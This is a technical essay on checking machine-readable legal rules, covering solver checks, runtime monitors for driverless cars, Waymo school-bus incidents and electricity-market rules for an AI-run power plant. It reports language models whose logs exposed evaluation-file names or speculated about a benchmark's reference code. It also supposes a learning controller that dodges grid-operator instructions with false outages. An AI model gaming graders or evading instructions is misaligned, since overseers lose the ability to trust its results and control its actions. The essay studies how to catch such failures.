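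Separating translation from inference has another advantage. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with Z3, a solver that works out what follows from a set of formulas. Z3 more often answered that it had too little information, while the models tended to draw conclusions that the formulas didn't support. For a controller, an explicit "unknown" is safer than a guess, and the coder also learns from it that a fact or a background assumption is missing.

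### Test cases written by lawyers

The simplest way to validate a draft is for a lawyer to describe some facts and decide the outcome before seeing the code. Such tests can catch slips like the copying error in the program for home sales.

Tests miss errors in the parts of a program they don't run. The 51 returns for 2024 used 98.6% of the boxes but only 73.1% of the branches, the alternative paths a program takes depending on the facts. GPT-6's perfect score therefore provided no evidence about the other 26.9%. A lawyer should write at least one case for every exception, one on each side of every threshold, and some that combine exceptions. Software can list the branches that the tests haven't reached.

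### Comparison with real outcomes

A lawyer who misreads a statute will write tests that share the misreading. Decided cases and official records don't have this weakness, because other people produced them. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized enterprises, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they have that status. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) coded the legal test for this status by hand and compared the program's results with 10,901 of these statements from the reports for 2015 to 2023. The program agreed with 89.1% of them.

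Several language models then wrote programs for the same test from different selections of the law. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, programs based on a fuller selection beat those based on a fixed list of articles by 2.1 percentage points when Bae graded them against the hand-written program, but by only 0.6 points when graded against the companies' statements. Some narrowing is inevitable because a program that matches the hand-written one more closely also reproduces its mistakes, so grading code against its author's own reading of the law can overstate its quality.

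A program can also give the right answer by applying the wrong rule. When Korea changed the test in 2015, a transitional clause let existing small companies keep their status until March 2018. One model wrote its program without this clause but gave the same companies an ordinary three-year grace period. This produced the same answers for the reports up to 2017, so test cases ending that year would not have caught the error.

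Records also contain errors. The companies assess themselves, and in a sample of 60 disagreements, missing facts such as ownership explained most of the gap better than a misreading of the law did. Court judgments are more authoritative, but there are far fewer of them, and disputes that reach court are rarely typical.

The answers also have to be hidden from the model. Bae withdrew a first round of runs after the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In a related test on German hospital rules, one model's working notes included speculation about the benchmark author's reference code. A model that guesses what the grader checks for can pass without translating the law correctly.

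### Contradictions and rules that nobody can break

A solver can check coded rules for contradictions without being given the right answer to any case. It searches for a way to make every formula true at once, and if there is none, the rules conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) applies this check to coded financial statutes before adding the facts of a case.

Passing a consistency check means little on its own, because rules pass if there is even one situation in which they all hold. For example, the rules "if the lane is blocked, cross the line" and "if the lane is blocked, do not cross the line" conflict whenever the lane is blocked, but a solver finds them consistent because both are true when the lane is clear. To expose the conflict, the tester has to check whether all the rules can hold while the lane is blocked, and then repeat the check for the premise of every other rule.

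The opposite search looks for rules that nobody can break. The tester uses the solver to look for a situation that violates the rule, and if there is none, the rule forbids nothing. This catches the mistake with "roundabouts and crossroads". If the draft uses "and", and the solver is given the fact that no car can be at both, it will find no possible violation.

These searches reveal an error, but a lawyer has to decide whether it is in the program or in the law. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used Prolog to detect an inconsistency in the US tax code. GPT-4o struggled to find it from the text without an expert's guidance.

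When the formulas in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* fail to show a known violation, the system rewrites them until they do. This automatic repair may fix a real mistake, but it may also produce formulas that fit that case and misstate the law for others.

### Changing one fact at a time

A lawyer can often say how a household's tax should change if one fact changes, even when the household's situation is so complicated that nobody knows exactly how much it owes. Software engineers call tests that check for such expected changes metamorphic. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the example of two US taxpayers who are identical except that one is blind. The blind taxpayer gets a larger deduction and so should never owe more than the other.

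Checking that a higher income never means less tax can miss some errors. In one example, a single taxpayer pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next part. A program that charges 12% on all income passes this check, but testing three incomes around the threshold exposes the mistake.

| Income | Correct tax | Increase | Tax at a flat 12% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,600 | $960 | | $1,152 | |
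| $11,600 | $1,160 | $200 | $1,392 | $240 |
| $13,600 | $1,400 | $240 | $1,632 | $240 |

Tests also need checking, since they can miss errors. The second increase should be larger than the first, but under the flat tax it isn't. The paper's general formula wouldn't catch this because it only requires two rates of increase to differ by less than 0.12, and under a flat tax they are equal.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues use a language model to derive such tests from tax documents. This saves a lot of work, but if the model misreads a provision, the same error may end up in both the program and its tests.

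### Comparing independent translations

People who translate the same law separately often disagree, as the experiments with human coders showed, and their disagreements can help find errors. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each translate ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Another model call matched conditions that meant the same thing. A solver then listed the combinations of facts on which two translations gave different results.

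The translations in 304 pairs had enough in common to compare meaningfully, and about half of these pairs disagreed on at least one combination. Translations with similar structures disagreed about as often as the others, so reading two versions side by side is a poor substitute for running the solver. A language model turned 148 representative disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

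One story described a system that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to police forces. Four translations of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system and four did not, because they differed on an exception that mentions law enforcement. In half of them, police use alone was enough for the exemption, while the other half also required that the police had lawfully acquired the data. The European Commission and civil-society groups disagree about the same exception, so the comparison had found a real dispute about the law.

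Another story, about a gym contract, revealed an ordinary mistake. One model required two conditions where the law requires only one of them.

The solver can't detect an error that two translations share. In the gym case, two models both treated a typical example of a non-negotiated term as the full definition of such a term. Models trained on similar texts may well share such errors, so at least one translation should come from a person who hasn't seen the others.

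### Equivalence checking and a faulty lane-change rule

In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) write Chinese traffic rules in two forms, as temporal formulas and as state machines, which are diagrams of situations and the moves between them. A program then checks whether the two forms of each rule agree on every possible sequence of events up to a time limit. The idea comes from chip design, where engineers routinely check that two versions of a circuit compute the same function.

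One of their rules forbids consecutive lane changes in the same direction. The team chose ten seconds as the minimum interval. An obvious formula for changes to the left, in simplified notation, is

G( ChangeLeft ⇒ ¬O[1,10] ChangeLeft )

One formula forbids a car to start moving left if it has done so in the last ten seconds, and a matching formula covers moves to the right. The state machine instead stores the direction of the car's latest move and clears it after ten seconds. A move to the left breaks the rule only if the stored direction is also left.

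Suppose a car moves left, returns to the right four seconds later, and moves left again after another four seconds. The formula flags a breach because the car also moved left eight seconds earlier, but the state machine does not, because the car's previous change was to the right. The car was never more than one lane from where it started, so it did not cross two lanes in a row. Wan and colleagues present this formula as a deliberate example of a mistranslation.

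Most of the other checks would have passed it.

| Check | What the tester tries | Result for the faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | Two moves to the left, five seconds apart | Passes: it reports a breach |
| Test case | Two moves to the left, 15 seconds apart | Passes: it reports no breach |
| Search for contradictions | Can a car obey the rule and still change lanes? | Passes: one change is allowed |
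| Search for an unbreakable rule | Can a car break it? | Passes: two quick moves to the left do |
| One fact changed | Lengthen the interval from five to 15 seconds | Passes: the breach disappears |
| Equivalence check | Every sequence of lane changes | Fails on left, right, left |

A lawyer who thought of this sequence could have turned it into a test case. The equivalence check doesn't depend on anyone thinking of it, provided that the state machine handles it correctly. The corrected formula uses the operator S, for "since":

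G( ChangeLeft ⇒ ¬( ¬ChangeRight S[1,10] ChangeLeft ) )

It forbids a move to the left only if the car moved left in the last ten seconds and hasn't moved right since. Wan and colleagues' program compared their own corrected formula with the state machine, going through about 16.7 million states, and found no difference. The result covers drives of up to 25 seconds with one reading per second. Such checks can take hours.

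The same team wrote both versions from the same reading of the law. If a court decided that weaving left, right and left within eight seconds counts as consecutive lane changes, both versions would be wrong but still match each other.

Comparing separately written versions is a stronger test. Han and colleagues sampled 50 boxes from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and used an AI agent to compare them with a reference program. The agent proved 43 of them equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences came from mistakes in Opus's program. The seventh came from a mistake in the reference program, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the tax instructions specify $200,000.

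### Why validation is now the bottleneck

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had completed a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. To trust the new version, a mathematician only has to read the definitions and the theorem's statement, because a proof checker has confirmed every step in between.

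Formalized law consists almost entirely of definitions and statements of rules. A proof can show that two formulas agree or that a controller obeys a formula, but it can't show that a formula matches a statute written in ordinary language, so a person has to compare the two. Faster drafting therefore gives lawyers more text to check. The law students who reviewed Catala code were divided on whether they could certify it.

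Better models make fewer mistakes, as the tax results show, and they can help with validation by writing test cases or explaining disagreements. That leaves the questions that have no agreed answer yet. For example, a more capable model could describe both readings of the police exception in the AI Act, but it couldn't make either one binding.

The aim is to use lawyers' time where it matters most. Automatic checks can run first because they need little legal input. Comparing independent translations can then identify the cases where different readings of the law give different results, and a lawyer can decide those before reviewing the rest of the code.

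### Who may declare the code correct

The transitional clause in the Korean rules, for example, lets existing small companies keep their status until March 2018 and excludes them from the ordinary grace period, but nobody has settled whether the exclusion applies only until that date or permanently. A company that is too large under the new test gets three more years if the exclusion is temporary, but loses its status at once if it is permanent.

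Bae found no court decision or official interpretation on this point. The two readings give different results for 189 company statements, and 130 of these fit the permanent exclusion. The practising lawyer Bae consulted also preferred that reading. This is good evidence, but a court could still decide otherwise. Even an official interpretation wouldn't settle the matter, because courts don't have to follow interpretations from the government's legislation ministry, though Korean agencies generally do.

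COHUBICOL's review of *Catala* points out that people who code the law usually have no authority to settle its meaning, which becomes a problem when others treat their code as if it had legal effect. The people who approve a specification can therefore vouch for different things. An engineer can confirm that the code passes its tests, and a lawyer can confirm that the reading is defensible. A regulator can state that it accepts the reading for its own supervision, and a court can give a binding interpretation. The record for each concretization should also state in what capacity each person approved it.

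Following the stricter of two plausible readings doesn't help when the two require opposite actions, or when a program has to compute a single amount or status. In those cases, the operator should ask the regulator before putting the system into service.

### What happens when the law changes

Courts may reinterpret a statute even when its text hasn't changed, so a team has to follow new judgments as well as new legislation. According to COHUBICOL's review, keeping up with these judgments, including decisions on fundamental rights, may take considerable effort.

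Amendments raise the question of which version applies to which facts. Bae's collection contains 39 versions of the Korean statute and 45 of the decree that implements it. Choosing the version in force on the date of the decision isn't always enough, as three examples from the study show:

- The Korean transitional clause preserved a company's old status after the new test had taken effect. Coding this clause, together with a limit of one grace period per company, raised agreement with the companies' statements by 5.1 percentage points for 2015 to 2017.
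- A Korean company's status for one period depends on its figures for an earlier one, so a change in the limits affects it only later.
- The US tax authority publishes many of the amounts for a tax year in the autumn before it. A program that picks the latest document in December will therefore apply next year's amounts to this year's income.

Each coded rule therefore needs at least two sets of dates, one for when the rule is in force and one for the events it covers. Old versions must stay available because a dispute about last year's conduct usually depends on last year's law. Even the end date of a rule can be contested. Korea's Supreme Court once held that a transitional clause in a tax statute had survived the statute's complete revision, and the Constitutional Court later found that reading unconstitutional.

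Vernie and Grabmair suggest also applying their method for comparing translations to a statute before and after an amendment. The solver would list the situations in which the outcome changes, and a lawyer would compare the list with the purpose of the amendment. An unexpected entry means that either the new code contains a mistake or the amendment has a consequence its drafters may not have intended.

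A controller also has to switch versions at the right moment. Suppose a grid battery's operator offers energy on 31 March for delivery on 1 April, when a new market rule takes effect. The transitional provisions determine which version governs the offer, so the controller can't simply switch at midnight. It should log the version it applied to each decision. If the team hasn't finished validating the new code by the effective date, it can restrict the controller to actions that are lawful under both versions, or hand the affected decisions to a person.

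## Connecting formal rules to a working controller

A validated rule affects a car only once engineers connect it to the driving software. They can use it in a proof before deployment, as a constraint inside the motion planner, or in a runtime monitor that blocks an action or hands control to a simpler backup controller. A single car can use all three.

| Where the rule acts | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on | Computing time |
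|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before deployment | No behaviour in the world model breaks the rule | The model matches the road, and the software stays the same | Often hours, but only once per software version |
| Constraint in the planner | The chosen path obeys the rule as far ahead as the planner looks | Correct sensing and prediction, and at least one lawful path | From 28 milliseconds to 4.9 seconds per plan in the rulebook tests |
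| Runtime monitor with a backup | The backup takes over before a breach | Correct sensing, an early enough warning and a backup that works | About 1.3 milliseconds per check on a test truck |

### Proof before deployment

A verifier can't check every possible drive one by one, so engineers often look for an invariant set, a set of states that the car can never leave once inside. If no state in the set breaks the rule, a car inside it obeys the rule for as long as the model holds. Mehdipour and colleagues describe work that uses such sets to prove that a car stays on the road.

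A stop line gives a simple example. Let x be the distance to the line, v the car's speed and a its braking rate. The car can still stop in time if

v² ≤ 2ax

Suppose the controller starts braking at rate a as soon as v² = 2ax. Every metre of braking lowers both v² and 2ax by 2a, so they stay equal until both reach zero, and the car stops at the line without crossing it.

At 10 m/s and a braking rate of 4 m/s², the car must start braking 12.5 m before the line. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², it will cross the line at about 7 m/s despite the proof.

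The number of states grows very quickly. With 100 possible values each for the car's position, its speed, the gap ahead and the other vehicle's speed, there are 100 million combinations. Each further vehicle adds a position and a speed, which multiplies the total by 10,000. Neural networks make verification harder still. Manas and colleagues report that exact verification is NP-hard for systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, so no known method is fast in every case. Approximate methods are faster, but they can fail to prove a rule that the system obeys.

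### Rules inside the planner

A planner usually plans a few seconds ahead and updates the plan several times a second. The simplest way to apply a rule is to remove options from the planner. For example, Manas and colleagues describe a planner that disables overtaking when it detects a no-passing zone. Engineers can also write a rule as an inequality, such as "gap ≥ 20 m", that every point on the planned path must satisfy.

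An optimizer can use the margins that signal temporal logic provides to find a safer path, whereas a plain "yes" would not indicate which changes would help. For a rule that must always hold, the path's margin is the smallest one at any point, so predicted gaps of 24, 22 and 21 m satisfy a 20 m minimum by 1 m.

The guarantee covers only the period that the plan covers. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s and plans three seconds ahead. The end of a stationary queue first affects its plans from 90 m away, but the car needs 112.5 m to stop at 4 m/s². It can't stop in time at that rate, even though every earlier plan was lawful. The usual remedy is to accept only plans that end in an invariant set, such as the set of states from which the car can still stop. Althoff and colleagues' methods include fail-safe planning, in which the car always keeps a checked plan for reaching a safe state in case it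 can't find a better one.

### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Yu and colleagues installed their monitor for Chinese traffic law in a self-driving truck and tested it on a closed section of expressway. Each check took only about 1.3 milliseconds, partly because the monitor skips articles that don't apply, such as those on left turns when the truck is on a motorway.

In one test, the truck had a target speed of 60 km/h and was following a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h. After 23.3 seconds the gap fell to the legal minimum of 50 m, and the monitor reported a breach until the truck changed lanes at 32.5 seconds. The monitor also detected the truck cutting in too close to another vehicle and driving on a lane line for more than six seconds. These three staged breaches show that the monitor can run on a real vehicle, but they provide little evidence of how often it would be wrong in ordinary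 traffic.

This monitor reports a breach only after it has begun, so preventing one requires earlier action. A truck that closes on another vehicle at 30 km/h and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 17 m to match its speed, so it must start braking at a gap of 67 m to keep a gap of 50 m.

Predictive monitors therefore apply the rules to future states. The method in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) checks the car's predicted states and replans if it finds a breach. Its developers tested it on recordings from the same congested Chinese motorways that Yu and colleagues used. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates probabilities instead. One of its example rules requires a car to start moving within 100 time units of a green light if nothing is in the way:

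G( GreenLight ∧ NoObstacle ⇒ F[0,100] Moving )

An ordinary monitor can't report a breach of this rule until all 100 time units have run out. A predictive monitor can warn after 80 units if a car that is still stationary is unlikely to start in the remaining 20.

To prevent a breach, the monitor also needs a backup controller to switch to. In the stop-line example, this could be a program that only brakes. Suppose the monitor checks the car's state every 0.1 seconds and a handover takes 0.2 seconds. At 10 m/s, the car could travel 3 m before the backup acts, so the monitor must switch at 15.5 m from the line instead of 12.5 m, and earlier if the main controller might accelerate in the meantime. The proof only has to cover the monitor and the backup, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

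Stopping isn't always a safe backup, however. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five driverless taxis blocked police and emergency crews who were heading to a shooting in Austin, Texas.

The monitor's thresholds should also depend on what it is used for. Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid accusing lawful drivers, so for left turns across oncoming traffic they chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 9 turns in their data and missed 42 that had disturbed or endangered someone. That may suit a regulator, but a monitor meant to protect other road users should be set to produce fewer misses, even if that means more false alarms.

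*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in four fields, including power systems and autonomous vehicles, and finds limited integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all of them.

### Allowing for sensor errors

Suppose a rule requires a gap of 20 m and the sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m. A reading of 20.5 m might mean a true gap of 19.5 m, so the reading has to be at least 21 m to ensure compliance. As a result, the car sometimes leaves 22 m when 20 m would be enough.

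Whether to add or subtract the margin depends on where the predicate appears in the formula. Germany, for example, requires lorries driving faster than 50 km/h on motorways to keep a gap of at least 50 m. If the measured gap can be off by 1 m and the measured speed by 2 km/h, the monitor should require a measured gap of at least 51 m whenever the measured speed exceeds 48 km/h. If it waited until the measured speed reached 52 km/h, a lorry could break the rule at a true speed of 51 km/h without any warning.

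Measurement errors also add up. For two cars at 30 m/s with equal brakes and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe-distance formula gave a gap of 9 m. If the rear car might be 0.5 m/s faster than measured and the front car 0.5 m/s slower, the required gap rises to 12.9 m. If the gap measurement could also be off by 1 m, the measured gap must be at least 13.9 m.

Many sensors have no fixed maximum error. Engineers can then require the rule to hold with a minimum probability, which Mehdipour and colleagues call a chance constraint:

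Pr( gap ≥ 20 m ) ≥ 1 − δ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a reading of 21 m leaves a 2.3% chance that the true gap is too short. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires a reading of about 22.4 m. Someone has to choose δ, just as someone has to choose the acceptable collision risk in a rulebook.

A margin in metres doesn't help when the car misreads a sign. If the car takes a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign and drives at 60 km/h, its data satisfy the formula "speed ≤ limit" even though it is breaking the law. Manas and colleagues warn that small changes to an image can make a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed limit. A monitor that relies on the same classification won't detect the mistake. Yu and colleagues' monitor, for example, receives its data from the truck's own driving system.

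A second source, such as a map, can expose some of these mistakes. The system can also keep several possible answers. A statistical method called conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, if the new images resemble those used to calibrate it. If the set for a sign contains both 30 and 80, the car can drive at 30 until it knows more.

Perception can also have its own specification. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a temporal logic for object recognition. One example rule requires that an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 remain a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. The rule is violated when the car detects a cyclist only intermittently, but not when it never detects the cyclist at all.

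### Predicting other road users

Most traffic rules depend on what other people do next. A planner can predict the most likely behaviour, or it can use set-based prediction, which covers everything the other vehicle might do. Suppose a car ahead travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 15 and 21.5 m further along, and after three seconds between 20 and 73.5 m.

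A car that had to avoid every place another vehicle could reach might never enter a busy roundabout. Designers can reduce the number of places it must avoid by assuming that other drivers obey the law, but then the guarantee holds only while they do. Althoff and colleagues argue that a car's compliance is fully controllable unless other road users break the rules. That seems right in principle, but it also assumes correct perception and rules that don't conflict.

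Sometimes another driver makes a rule impossible to satisfy. If a vehicle cuts in 8 m ahead of a car that must keep a 20 m gap, the car is immediately in breach, whatever its planner does. If both are travelling at the same speed and the car then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about 3.5 seconds to restore the gap. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues allow three seconds, so a planner that treats their formula as a hard constraint must brake harder or find no solution. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) proposes a module that would keep the planner's problem solvable by cancelling breaches of non-mandatory rules when traffic conditions justify it. Like the planned breaches in a rulebook, these cancellations need narrow conditions and a log.

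Another solution is to write the assumption about other drivers into the specification as a contract: if they keep their side, the car keeps its own. The wording matters a great deal. Consider

G( OthersLawful ) ⇒ G( CarLawful )

Suppose a contract says "if other drivers always obey the rules, the car always obeys them too". If one other driver speeds for a moment, the first part is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the car does for the rest of the journey. A safer contract excuses the car only for a breach that the other driver caused, and only for as long as the car needs to recover.

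### A field test of 20 driving systems

Jian and colleagues put a compliance monitor in the boots of cars at a national autonomous-driving competition in China. Twenty driving systems from research institutions went through 15 urban scenarios on real roads, with simulated traffic added. The monitor compared each car's movements with requirements that a language model had helped to derive from Chinese law.

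More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crossings. Seventeen of the 20 crossed lane markings illegally, for example by changing lanes over a solid white line. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

These rates don't describe ordinary driving, because the team designed the scenarios to provoke breaches and the entrants were research systems. The results are more useful for diagnosing why the systems failed. The other road users were simulated, so poor camera images probably didn't cause the failures to give way. Jian and colleagues suspect that many of the systems treat other road users as objects to avoid and don't represent who has priority.

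### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

The best-documented breaches by cars in commercial service concern a rule that is easy to state. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In simplified form:

G( SchoolBusStopped ∧ SignalsActive ⇒ ¬PassBus )

Waymo's driverless taxis broke this rule repeatedly, though nobody was hurt. Austin's school district documented 19 passings in 2025, one while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six more in Atlanta, and video of these shows a car crossing a double yellow line at least three times.

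The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report that a Waymo car had stopped beside a school bus and then driven around the front of it. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign from the angle at which it approached, which would make this a failure of perception.

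In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed a larger group of incidents to a different cause. Its software included features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such incidents until a software release in August 2025 changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

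The car in these cases had recognized the bus and was yielding to it. After a wrong prediction, the planner gave making way priority over staying stopped, the kind of ranking error that rulebooks are supposed to expose. A separate monitor with the formula above could have blocked the manoeuvre if it had received the correct state of the bus's signals. The case also shows why a proof is no longer valid when the software changes, since a change elsewhere made the features for priority vehicles dangerous even though nobody had modified them.

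The first known event of this kind happened on 22 September 2025. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 related citations. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The passings continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This is the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA. The remote worker was in effect another sensor with its own error rate. A wrong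 "No" is much worse than a wrong "Yes", so a cautious design would have kept the car still until a second source confirmed the "No".

| Incident | Where the failure lay | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Passing that prompted the October 2025 investigation | Perception: the signals weren't visible from the car's angle | Waymo |
| Passings behind the recall, September to November 2025 | Prediction and planning: making way outranked staying stopped | Waymo, in its recall report |
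| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Perception: a remote worker gave the wrong answer | NTSB, preliminary |
| Austin, 25 March 2026 | Not yet established | NTSB is investigating, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* |

None of the explanations so far involves a gap in the law or a vague term. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

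Human drivers pass school buses too, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. NPR cites independent analyses that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers overall. But a low crash rate doesn't establish compliance with a particular law, and a fault in shared software can recur in every car in a fleet until the company fixes it.

A company also needs to decide what to do before it has a fix. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations once it has proof that its software breaks the law. A specification could set these criteria in advance, for example by requiring the company to withdraw its cars from bus routes during school hours after a set number of confirmed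 breaches.

### Citing a car without a driver

In 2025, a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, California, but the officers couldn't issue a ticket. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains that California's moving violations applied to a person's driving licence, and the car had no driver. Driverless taxis could still get parking tickets, and SAN's *No driver, no ticket?* reports that they received 589 in San Francisco in 2024.

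Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a vehicle's manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the incident and can suspend the permits of manufacturers that don't comply. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). It is hard to work out in that time whether the fault lay in a rule, the perception or the planning unless the car has logged its predicates, the rules it applied and the plans it rejected.

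A further California law lets local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, as IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports. The time limit is easy to code:

G( BlocksResponders ⇒ F[0,30 min] ¬BlocksResponders )

A controller with only this formula could block an ambulance for 29 minutes. The 30-minute threshold determines when a penalty applies. The ordinary duty to make way for emergency vehicles applies from the start, so the specification needs a separate, much stricter formula for it.

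## Worked example of adding market rules to a power-plant controller

Suppose an AI system runs a gas-fired power plant in California and also decides at what price to offer its electricity. The plant's size and costs are those of two units at Huntington Beach that a JP Morgan subsidiary controlled in 2010. Each could produce between 91 and about 225 MW, at a cost of about $45 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at minimum output. JP Morgan later paid $410 million to settle a case about its offers from these and other plants. The example can therefore test a specification against offers that a regulator's staff considered manipulative.

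The specification starts with a layer of physical limits and adds a layer of coded market rules. JP Morgan's best-known bidding strategy would have satisfied both, so the example includes an attempt at a third layer.

### Physical limits

In this table, the output range comes from the Huntington Beach units and the other figures are illustrative.

| Limit | Formula | What the world model must include |
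|---|---|---|
| Output, in MW | G( Running ⇒ 91 ≤ Output ≤ 225 ) | How fast the plant can change its output |
| Voltage, as a share of its normal value | G( 0.95 ≤ Voltage ≤ 1.05 ) | Nearby demand |
| Line loading | G( LineFlow ≤ LineRating ) | Other plants that use the same line |
| Frequency | G( Frequency < 59.9 Hz ⇒ F[0,10] ExtraPower ) | How quickly the plant can add power |

The frequency formula requires a response within ten seconds, but it doesn't require the frequency to stay at 60 Hz, the normal value in the United States. Frequency depends on every plant and consumer on the grid, so no single plant can guarantee it. The load on a line also depends on other plants. If a line can carry 300 MW and other plants may put up to 120 MW on it, this plant must stay below 180 MW, although it could produce 225 MW.

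From February 2025 to May 2026, Oxford researchers worked on a related problem for electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, one central program can't direct millions of such devices, so the project used many learning agents that coordinate with each other. These agents lack safety guarantees, which keeps grid operators from adopting them. The project's aims, none of which concerned market conduct, were to build a series of test problems, a platform for training and testing the agents, and a link to the "gatekeeper" in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

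The four formulas don't concern it either, because none of them contains a price.

### Market rules that are easy to code

A regional grid operator manages the wholesale market and decides which plants run. The day before delivery, plants submit offers, and the operator's software picks the cheapest combination that meets expected demand. A real-time market adjusts this plan shortly before delivery. In both markets, the operator ordinarily pays plants the market price at their location, even if they offered to sell for less.

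A steam plant can't run below its minimum output, so it makes two offers. One is an hourly price for running at the minimum, and the other is a price per MWh for anything above it. In 2010, California's market rules limited both:

G( MinimumLoadOffer ≤ 2 × EstimatedCost )

G( −30 ≤ EnergyOffer ≤ 750 )

A negative offer means that the plant would pay the operator to take its electricity. The upper limit later rose to $1,000.

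The second layer also needs rules about what the plant reports, because the operator's software relies on it. In October 2010, JP Morgan told the Midwest's grid operator, MISO, that a plant in Michigan had to run for at least 20 hours once started. The true figure was four hours. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates US wholesale electricity markets, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) quotes an email in which JP Morgan's own compliance staff called this a violation. A formula can forbid it:

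G( ReportedMinimumRun = TrueMinimumRun )

The true value has to come from a source the controller can't change, such as the manufacturer's documents.

Recent cases suggest further predicates. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025*, which also covers 2026, describes a New York plant that sold more capacity than it had and didn't report reductions in its output. FERC also investigated whether Terra-Gen had disconnected two California plants from the operator's automatic control, or claimed unjustified outages, to avoid instructions to reduce output. Terra-Gen paid a $4.95 million penalty and admitted every alleged violation except manipulation, which it neither admitted nor denied. A controller that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid instructions in the same way, so the specification should allow it to disconnect or report an outage only when an independent log shows a fault or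 planned maintenance.

### New York's conduct and impact tests

A plant can also raise the market price by asking so much that the operator has to buy from a more expensive competitor. Any other plants the owner has then earn more. This is called economic withholding, and New York's grid operator, NYISO, expresses its rule against this as arithmetic. The details below come from NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*, part of its market rules (the "tariff"), as of June 2025.

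NYISO first estimates what the plant would offer in a competitive market. This "reference level" is usually the lower of the mean and the median of the plant's accepted offers in competitive periods over the past 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices. If there is too little data, NYISO can use past market prices, or costs it has discussed with the owner.

The conduct test flags an offer that exceeds the reference level R by more than 300 percent or $100/MWh, whichever is lower:

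Offer > R + min(3R, 100)

| Reference level | 300 percent of it | Allowed increase | Highest offer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | $60 | $80 |
| $45 | $135 | $100 | $145 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $200 |

Offers below $25 always pass.

NYISO replaces a flagged offer with the reference level only if the offer also has a material effect. In the impact test, NYISO compares the market's result with and without the flagged offer. The effect is material if the offer raises the hourly price by 200 percent or $100/MWh, whichever is lower. Suppose a plant with a reference level of $45 offers at $160. If this raises the market price from $60 to $130, NYISO keeps the offer, because the $70 increase is below both limits. If it raises the price from $50 to $160, NYISO can replace the offer.

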